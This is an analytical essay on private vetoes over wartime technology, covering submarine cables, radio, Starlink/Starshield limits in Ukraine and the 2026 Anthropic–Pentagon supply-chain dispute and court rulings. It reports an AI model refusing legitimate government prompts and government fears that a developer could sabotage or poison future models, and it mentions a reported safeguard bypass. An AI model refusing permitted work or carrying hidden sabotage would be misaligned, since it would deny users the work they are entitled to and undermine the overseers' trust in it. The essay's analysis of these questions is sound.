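# Private vetoes over strategic communications, from the telegraph to frontier AI

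## How a private firm can block a state's use of a technology in wartime

On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Ukrainian military drones began losing their satellite links in flight once they passed a certain speed. The links ran over Starshield, the military-grade version of the Starlink satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Nobody had warned Ukraine's forces, and some units cancelled missions, as The Straits Times reported in *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026).

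Since the telegraph, armies have depended on networks they did not own. Private companies laid most of the submarine cables that carried government messages in the late nineteenth century, Guglielmo Marconi's companies ran many of the early radio stations, and commercial satellites now carry control signals for weapons. AI models are a recent addition. A few companies train the most capable ones, and American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In each case, an owner with its own commercial interests, and sometimes its own moral or political views, could withhold something a government wants for a war.

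A private firm has a veto if it can in practice stop or limit a state's use of a technology that the state cannot replace in time, whether or not the law gives the firm that power. A contractual right to refuse service is not enough if the firm has no way to enforce its refusal. A firm that has promised uninterrupted service may still be able to cut it off during a mission, and damages awarded two years later would not undo the harm to that mission.

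### Five forms of veto

The most direct way for a firm to block a state's use of a technology is to refuse to sell it or to renew a contract. More often, a firm sells the technology but forbids certain uses through a contract term or a technical limit. Anthropic's policy for its military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

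A firm can also decline to extend a service to a new place or a new task. The standard example dates from 2022, when Ukrainian forces prepared a naval drone strike on Russia's Black Sea Fleet off occupied Crimea and needed Starlink to carry it out. According to Lunić's *Who Holds the Switch?* (2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, Musk declined to activate the service there on the ground that the strike risked escalation. Alina Utrata's *Starlink, the Cloud, and Corporate Dependency* (2025), published on Verfassungsblog, instead reports that Musk disabled access the Ukrainians already had, in the middle of the operation. Musk himself says he refused to activate it. Another CEPA article mentions the confusion and concludes that the effect is the same either way. That is true of the military effect but less so of the legal one, since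 switching off a service takes away something the customer had, while declining to extend it may break no promise.

Degrading a service is subtler than cutting it off. The October 2026 limits left Starshield working for stationary users. The link failed above about 160 km/h, and the Russian jet-powered drones that Ukraine's interceptors chase fly at about 400 km/h, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’*. A firm that disrupts one use of its network without affecting the rest does itself less harm and can more easily deny the act.

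Last, a firm can raise its price during a conflict. Lunić cites reports that SpaceX did so for military satellite services during American operations against Iran in 2026. The Pentagon paid because it could not realistically replace the service in the middle of a campaign. This can count as a veto even though the Pentagon kept the service, because such a price rise works only if the customer knows that the seller could stop providing it. A poorer state might have had to do without.

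### When a refusal bites

Most suppliers can refuse and few can hurt a state by it. Governments have bought from arms makers for centuries, Lunić points out, without losing strategic control of the relationship. What Lunić calls "switch power" appears only where four conditions hold together:

1. The service is central to the operation and more than a convenience.
2. No comparable substitute exists.
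3. No substitute could enter service in time.
4. The provider keeps real discretion over access, price, coverage or conditions of use, and does more than carry out fixed instructions.

A technology's centrality has to be judged separately for each task. Starlink does not work inside Russia, so the Ukrainian drones that attack Russian oil refineries communicate by other means. SpaceX therefore had leverage over Ukraine's interceptors and its strikes in occupied territory, but not over the refinery campaign, which Washington was pressing Kyiv to stop that month.

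The second and third conditions both concern substitutes, and the third follows logically from the second. They are listed separately because substitutes take time to build, so a firm can hold a veto now even if it loses it within a few years. Amazon is building a rival constellation called Leo, and the European Union is funding another, IRIS². Either may one day reduce reliance on SpaceX, but neither can help a brigade that has a mission tonight. Lunić similarly warns that a backup provider named in a procurement annex may be unable to take over a mission once fighting has begun.

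Discretion is the hardest of the four to establish from outside. On 14 October Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that the military, and ultimately the president, decide any limits. Two US officials and a Western official gave a matching account in The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), but a senior official denied that the president had made any such request. Ten days later Musk wrote that SpaceX had "simply enforced our terms", as Zoria (2026) reported in *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*. SpaceX was carrying out someone else's veto if the earlier statement is true, but exercising its own if the later one is. The public evidence does not settle which, and the answer determines whether Ukraine should be arguing with a company or a government.

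### Who can physically stop the service

A submarine cable comes ashore at a landing station, where the company's staff and machines handle every message. The company can refuse, delay or read any message there, and so can any government whose soldiers can reach the station. A cable between two countries has a station at each end, and a ship can cut the cable at sea by dragging a grapnel along the seabed to hook it. The owner's veto is therefore weak against a state where the cable lands and much stronger against a distant state whose messages only pass through.

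A radio station consists of a transmitter, a mast, a power source and trained operators, usually on one site. Whoever holds the site can shut the station down, and the state where it stands can easily seize it. Nobody owns the path through the air, so an enemy can listen in or jam the signal. A radio link also needs someone at the far end, so a firm that runs the coastal stations can prevent a foreign ship from communicating with them by telling the station operators not to answer.

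The customer of a satellite network holds only the terminal. The operator runs everything else from its own control sites and can set limits by place and by account. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) describes how this works in Ukraine, drawing on Kirill Lyukov of the Serhiy Prytula Charitable Foundation, which supplies the Ukrainian army. After Starlink's operator blocked Russian troops from using it in the occupied territories, terminals there began to lose their connection at speeds above roughly 70 km/h. Ukrainian units were exempt because they had special military accounts. On this description, the operator could ground a drone remotely by removing the exemption from its account. Several units first lost their links at 72 to 75 km/h, which would fit that explanation, though Lyukov did not rule out a software fault. Zelenskyy said Ukraine also drove Starshield-connected vehicles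 into neighbouring European countries to test the connection, and that it worked normally at speed there.

An AI model is a very large file of numbers run on computers, and a firm's power to block its use depends mostly on whose computers they are. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer receives every request and can filter it, refuse it or close the account. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. In 2025 that version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem.

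The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, the version for national security work. A monitor on that version records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them and the monitor cannot change what the model does. Anthropic's prohibitions on the Pentagon's use are purely contractual. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a court declaration by Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, who wrote that the company has no remote "kill switch" and can deliver updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, a government lawyer did not dispute that deployed models are beyond Anthropic's reach but argued that the danger lay in future updates.

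So a developer that has handed over its model keeps less control than a satellite operator does. The model retains whatever behaviour the developer trained into it, including any tendency to refuse. The developer can sue over a breach of terms if it learns of one, but its main remaining power is to decline to supply the next model. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told Anthropic in February 2026 that its competitors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. By the definition above, Anthropic's control over the copies already installed was closer to a use restriction than to a veto, because it could not switch them off.

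### What a state can do about it

Governments have tried seven responses, singly or in combination.

- Seizure: the government takes temporary control of the property in an emergency, leaves ownership where it was and owes compensation.
- Nationalization: ownership passes to the state for good.
- Contract: the state writes what it needs into an agreement, such as guaranteed service or the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term, under which it may use an AI model for any purpose the law permits.
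- Favoured company: the state builds up or protects a private firm so that the service stays in friendly hands.
- Substitute: the state finds another supplier, or builds its own system, that can take over the task within the time the conflict allows.
- Exclusion: the state stops buying from the firm and bars its contractors from using the firm's product in state work.
- Accommodation: the state leaves the firm in control and fits its own plans to the firm's terms.

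A state can seize or nationalize a technology only if it can reach the assets and has people who can run them afterwards. Arranging contracts and building up favoured companies takes years of peacetime preparation. Excluding a firm as a supplier also deprives the state of the firm's service, so it makes sense only if the state has a substitute or can manage without one. Hegseth told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses or face either exclusion or compulsion under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defence. These threats were in tension, because the Pentagon would hardly need to compel a firm it could comfortably exclude.

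A state's options depend on whether its law governs the firm. The firm's home state can legislate against it, regulate it or seize it, though courts may block such measures. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the California court held the measures against Anthropic largely unlawful in August 2026, but in September a federal appeals court, ruling under a different statute, upheld the Pentagon's action. A client state, meaning a foreign state that depends on the service, lacks these powers over the firm and can only bargain with it. Utrata observes that Ukraine could not physically take over satellites as earlier governments could take over telegraph stations, and that states in this position may only be able to plead.

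In October 2026, Ukrainian officials spent two days telephoning the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon to find out why Starlink had slowed down. On 24 October, Ukraine's defence minister announced that full speed had returned and credited "direct dialogue" and Zelenskyy's diplomacy with Washington (ABC News, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*, 2026). A month later, Zelenskyy was complaining of limits again (The New Voice of Ukraine, *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*, 2026). He told reporters that SpaceX had by then denied restricting anything and blamed a technical problem (Cook, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, 2026).

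A client state has one source of leverage in peacetime, because a satellite company needs its licence to sell there. That leverage weakens when the home state backs the company. Utrata cites leaked documents in which the US State Department pushed its officials to seek approvals for satellite services during trade talks, often naming Starlink, and notes that Lesotho granted Starlink a licence after Washington had imposed 50% tariffs on the country. Governments with no part in the service can also put pressure on the firm. Lunić writes that China froze the expansion of Tesla's Shanghai factory over data security concerns connected with Starlink's role in Ukraine. Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, the separate company that operates Starlink.

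States and private operators have been meeting in these positions since the American Civil War:

| Date | Service | What happened | Form of veto or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1862 | American telegraphs | Congress authorizes President Lincoln to take over the lines | Seizure |
| 1870 | British telegraphs | The Post Office takes over the inland lines; overseas cables stay in private hands | Nationalization, at home only |
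| 1906 | Marconi's radio stations | After Marconi's stations refuse ships with rival equipment, a convention in Berlin obliges coastal stations to serve all | Refusal to supply, then regulation by treaty |
| 1914 | German overseas cables | Britain cuts them at the outbreak of war | Denial by an enemy state |
| 1918–1919 | American telephones and telegraphs | Washington takes control, then returns the lines after a year | Seizure |
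| 1919 | American Marconi | General Electric buys it out and forms the Radio Corporation of America | Favoured company |
| 1947 | Cable & Wireless | Britain takes the company into public ownership | Nationalization |
| 1979 | Inmarsat satellites | The treaty that founds the organization, and confines it to peaceful purposes, enters into force | Use restriction |
| 2022 | Starlink near Crimea | Ukraine's naval drones have no link for a strike | Service not extended, or withdrawn |
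| February 2026 | Claude | Anthropic keeps two prohibitions; Washington bars the company | Use restriction, then exclusion |
| 2026 | SpaceX military services | The price reportedly rises during operations against Iran; the Pentagon pays | Price rise, then accommodation |
| October 2026 | Starshield in Ukraine | Links fail above a set speed | Degraded service |

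## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

Until early 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Its counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. A month later the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. Anthropic's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans applied to the Pentagon's work throughout this period. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this history as undisputed in her order of 27 August 2026.

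### Two bans and a new contract term

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to deploy Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept the "all lawful uses" term, which would also cover contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

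Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from early December until 4 March. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Michael later described this as a demand for an approval role in the chain of operational decisions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage policy itself. Both descriptions fit the offer, since allowing exceptions by telephone would soften a ban but would also make some of a commander's decisions depend on a company official.

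On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, conceding to Anthropic would have required an exception to the department's own policy. The Pentagon publicly denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that was so, the bans would have interfered little with the Pentagon's planned operations, and the two sides were mostly arguing over who would decide what the bans covered.

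### The question about the Maduro operation

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive afterwards questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. He said this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that press reports, which Anthropic put into the court record, named the contractor as Palantir, a defence software firm, and the operation as the Maduro raid.

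Nobody has established what the executive asked. Judge Lin noted that the question could have concerned Claude's ability to do the task, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else, and that Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in that situation. The appeals court in Washington took a more serious view, describing a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered the operation that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. That description is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, which called the use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. Still, a supplier's questions about a past operation might reasonably make a military customer worry about future ones.

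### From ultimatum to removal order

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to exclude the company if it refused, or to compel it under the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not in good conscience give the Pentagon the access it wanted. During the negotiations he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

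President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which on its face covered work unrelated to defence.

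Michael completed a four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day the notice reached Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to agreeing contract language. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, which put the deadline at the start of September.

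In court, the government described narrower restrictions than those in Hegseth's post. Its lawyers said that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an account from the law firm Wiley. The government's lawyers also conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the ban on all commerce with Anthropic, but he had still not withdrawn it when Judge Lin ruled in August.

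### Why two courts heard the case

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws at once, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The laws are similar, and much of the litigation depended on a few differences in their wording.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
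| Who can use it | The secretary of defense | The head of any covered agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Where Anthropic challenged it | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
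| Outcome so far | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the exclusion 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 4713 also entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the agency acts, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delaying them. Only the D.C. Circuit can review actions under that section, so Anthropic had to challenge its section 4713 designation there. It challenged the other designation and the two social media orders in California, under the ordinary law for reviewing federal agencies. It filed both cases on 9 March.

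The first rulings left one designation suspended and the other in force. Judge Lin blocked the social media orders and the § 3252 designation on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during an active conflict.

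### Judge Lin's ruling: retaliation on a slim record

Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but held that it had gone much further by punishing a critic in violation of the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest the deterrent effect. Judge Lin relied on the officials' words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

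The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Judge Lin thought it had not shown this, since the two bans had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The government had also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the contract's terms, and Judge Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have spared the company. That inference is open to challenge, because a signature would have been some evidence of good faith, and the Pentagon could say that it suspected the next model because of the refusal.

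The record behind the designation was thin. Michael's four pages were the entire rationale, and he wrote them after two of the three measures Anthropic was challenging. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the official negotiating the contract, made it. The file contained no discussion of less intrusive measures beyond a statement that none were available.

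The government's reasons also changed during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in model updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, but said that a lack of trust set Anthropic apart.

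The government's own conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Judge Lin cited Michael's friendly email of 4 March and the National Security Agency and NASA's use of Mythos, a new Anthropic model they had reportedly begun deploying in April. She also found that § 3252 did not fit the facts, because Congress had aimed it at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She held that the government had violated due process by acting before Anthropic could answer the charges. Given the chance, the company could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to installed models.

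Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, end its contracts by lawful means, and buy from another company.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling: "manipulate" needs no bad motive

Four weeks later Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under § 4713. He reasoned that the statute's definition of a supply chain risk covers manipulation by anyone, not only an enemy, if it could deny users some function of the product. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and in his view a refusal denies the user a function. Bot Mutiny quotes his reason for setting aside Anthropic's good intentions, which is that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

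The D.C. Circuit's opinion relied heavily on facts about restrictions inside the model. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains the model on a written constitution of values. The majority added that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. These trained refusals are separate from the two contested bans, which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government raised repeatedly in California, came from the commercial version of Claude. The majority's evidence therefore shows that Anthropic can shape what Claude refuses, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic had shaped the Pentagon's version against the Pentagon's wishes.

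Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company reshapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". This is the majority's best point, because a military that wants current AI has to keep taking new models from whoever trains them. But Judge Lin had described how the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and how the Pentagon decides when to install it. The government offered no evidence in California that this testing would miss a vulnerability Anthropic had introduced. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The majority thought this opacity supported exclusion, while Judge Lin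 thought it proved little because every rival's model is opaque too.

On procedure, the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each contractor's every use of Claude. It held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, considered the company's response and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision.

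On free speech, the two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same sequence of events. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and had still won the $200 million agreement. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Lin had stressed that Anthropic's usage bans were just as old and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. The timing cannot settle whether the Pentagon was responding to the refusal or the public criticism, because the statement of 26 February was both. The courts' real disagreement was over Hegseth's post. Judge Lin treated its insults as direct evidence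 of motive, while Katsas thought such rhetoric a poor guide to lawfulness and found that the post also made a complaint about the contract.

The rulings do not formally conflict. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about the narrower wording of § 3252. But the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its supply chain.

### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

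Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, without deciding the free speech claim. Because "manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, she read it to cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

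The text gives the majority some support, since Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary" and attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. Henderson replied that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The government's concession in California makes this worry more serious. If all such models are opaque and training a refusal counts as manipulation, a secretary could exclude almost any developer over a disagreement alone. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words describe different threats.

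Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the panel gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to agree, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

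By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. On that day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and even if the court rehears this one, it may not reverse the panel's ruling.

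### What Anthropic could and could not stop

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The company's actual powers depended on the stage at which it acted.

Anthropic could decline terms before signing a contract, and it did. It had no veto over a model already installed because it could not shut the model down, and the government stopped claiming that it could during the California case. Even the telephone exception that Michael objected to would have depended on the Pentagon choosing to call.

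Anthropic regained influence with the next model, which it could withhold or train to refuse more requests. Whether this amounted to a veto depended on how quickly the Pentagon could find a substitute, and the length of the phase-out roughly suggests how long the government thought that would take. Trump allowed six months and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. The government would have had less reason to demand the company's help if it could have managed immediately with the installed copies or a rival's model.

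### Rivals' terms and the removal of Claude

Hegseth told Amodei in February that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply it with AI. The evidence about that deal in the California case is second-hand. It comes from an internal memorandum, published by the news site The Information, in which Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on as "safety theater". Amodei was an angry competitor, so his account is weak evidence of the contract's terms, but it suggests that OpenAI at least presented the deal as including some safeguard. Hegseth's January instruction covered every Pentagon contract for AI services, so a developer signing afterwards presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form. But some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal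 capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Judge Lin's injunction then slowed the process. In April the administration was complying with it and letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, a National Review opinion piece hostile to the designation.

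Accounts conflict on how far the Pentagon had got in removing Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that after the March notice the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. But the government argued to Judge Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and her order of 27 August, days before the 180-day deadline, still referred to Anthropic tools "currently in use". The order contains no count of the systems that had moved to another model. The September ruling increased the pressure on the Pentagon's suppliers. By 2 October, in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome were advising contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue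 from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients.

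## The view that the state must have the last word

In the post announcing Anthropic's exclusion, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California printed in full in its August order, Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people alone would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Many people who would use milder language agree with him. They argue that decisions about force belong to officials whom voters can remove and courts can hold to the law, and that a supplier who limits the use of its product replaces those officials' judgment with its own. They add that commanders cannot plan around a tool that might refuse a request in the middle of an operation. They also consider the supplier's limits unnecessary, because the law already restricts how the military can use the product.

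People who accept this view still disagree about what the state may do when a firm refuses. Some think the state should simply buy from another company. Others would punish or compel the firm, and a few want the government to own the technology.

### Who answers for the use of force

Michael made the democratic case to reporters in February, saying that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and everyone else complies. He argued that a company that adds policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" takes a power nobody gave it, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026).

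Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, has a sharper version of this argument. He says that even a contract that forbids only the targeting of innocent civilians gives the supplier a say in deciding who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who rejects Luckey's conclusion, considers this the best argument on that side. It also applies to Anthropic's two bans, because neither "autonomous" weapons nor "mass" surveillance has a settled meaning.

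*AI Companies and the State* (2026), from the Boston Global Forum, a policy group, focuses more on institutions. The forum wants companies to be free to innovate because governments cannot move as fast. But it warns that firms that hold strategic AI and act with full autonomy gain a "private sovereignty" over defence, and that in a crisis nobody may know who is responsible. It proposes a compact in which the state keeps the final decision and government contracts include scope limits, audits, incident reports and enforceable remedies. Anthropic had roughly such scope limits, so one can accept the forum's principle without accepting "all lawful uses".

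Accountable officials had also agreed to Anthropic's bans. A former Trump administration official, interviewed in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, said that the Biden administration accepted them and that the Trump administration kept them when it expanded the contract in summer 2025. New officials may want better terms, and Michael thought the Biden officials who signed the first deals had been "asleep at the wheel", but striking a bad bargain is a weaker charge than usurpation. Hegseth introduced the "all lawful uses" term by memorandum, without a vote in Congress. Gruber (2026), a technology writer, remarked that Congress was absent from the whole affair.

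Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll is awkward for anyone who defends unrestricted military use in the people's name, but it does not refute Michael, whose claim is about who has the authority to decide.

Secrecy is a harder problem for the accountability argument, because voters cannot punish a decision they never hear about. Only a small number of officials, judges and members of Congress can check classified operations. Michael objected even to Anthropic asking how Claude had been used in the Maduro raid. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that the company was "trying to get classified information". Anthropic called his account of the exchange false and said it discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. But secrecy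 also prevents Anthropic from serving as a check, because it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov and would seldom learn that anyone had broken its terms.

Voters cannot hold anyone to account for a decision unless they can find out who made it, and sometimes it is unclear which official did. In 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos model, over a reported way of bypassing its safeguards. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision together, and who had the authority remains unclear. The confusion resembles that over who ordered the Starshield limits in October, although this episode concerned a product's release rather than its use in war.

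### Planning around a product that may refuse

Michael says the Maduro raid showed him how exposed the Pentagon was. He thought that if a guardrail stopped the software during the next such operation, American troops might be left at risk. He raised this with Hegseth, and it became a "whoa moment" for the department's leaders (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). Until shortly before the break, Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified settings.

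Michael's objection to bans with exceptions came from the negotiations. He told Pirate Wires that when he took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio in August 2025, he found 25 pages of things he could not do, including using Claude to plan strikes with missiles or bombs. So he presented Anthropic with scenarios. In one, hundreds of drones descend at night on a sleeping base, and only a laser directed by AI can respond in time. Anthropic granted an exception. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to act. Michael says this scenario prompted the demand for a telephone call, a description Anthropic has called "patently false".

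Michael's difficulty would remain even without the telephone call. He could not foresee every exception that a department of three million people would need, and he told The Republic that he could not predict all the uses of AI over the next 20 years. With a general permission limited only by law, neither side would have to guess at future uses.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, turned this into a legal argument. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) argued that once a company is "materially intertwined" with national security operations, the government may treat conditional supply as a supply-chain concern. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a reply to Judge Lin, added that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never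 intends sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned similarly a month later.

The worry about dependence is sound, but the "all lawful uses" term does little to relieve it. The term changes what the Pentagon may do under the contract but does not change the model, which can still refuse a lawful request because of its training or get it wrong. The two bans were purely contractual, so they could not interrupt a mission. A commander gets more protection from thorough testing and from having a second model to switch to. Michael evidently saw this too. He brought in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and said he wanted every developer on the same terms "because I need redundancy".

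Ma reported that the armed forces were using Claude to help identify potential targets in the war on Iran by early March, the same week the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department was keeping within Anthropic's terms and offering senior leaders extensions beyond the six-month phase-out. The two bans evidently did not stop commanders from using Claude for planning in that war. Michael could fairly reply that they used it because nothing else was ready, which was why he was alarmed.

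### What existing law leaves open

Michael told reporters that the country has a "robust set of laws about surveillance" and that the department has had regulations on autonomous systems for years. If so, a supplier's ban either repeats the law or, as was at issue here, forbids something the law allows.

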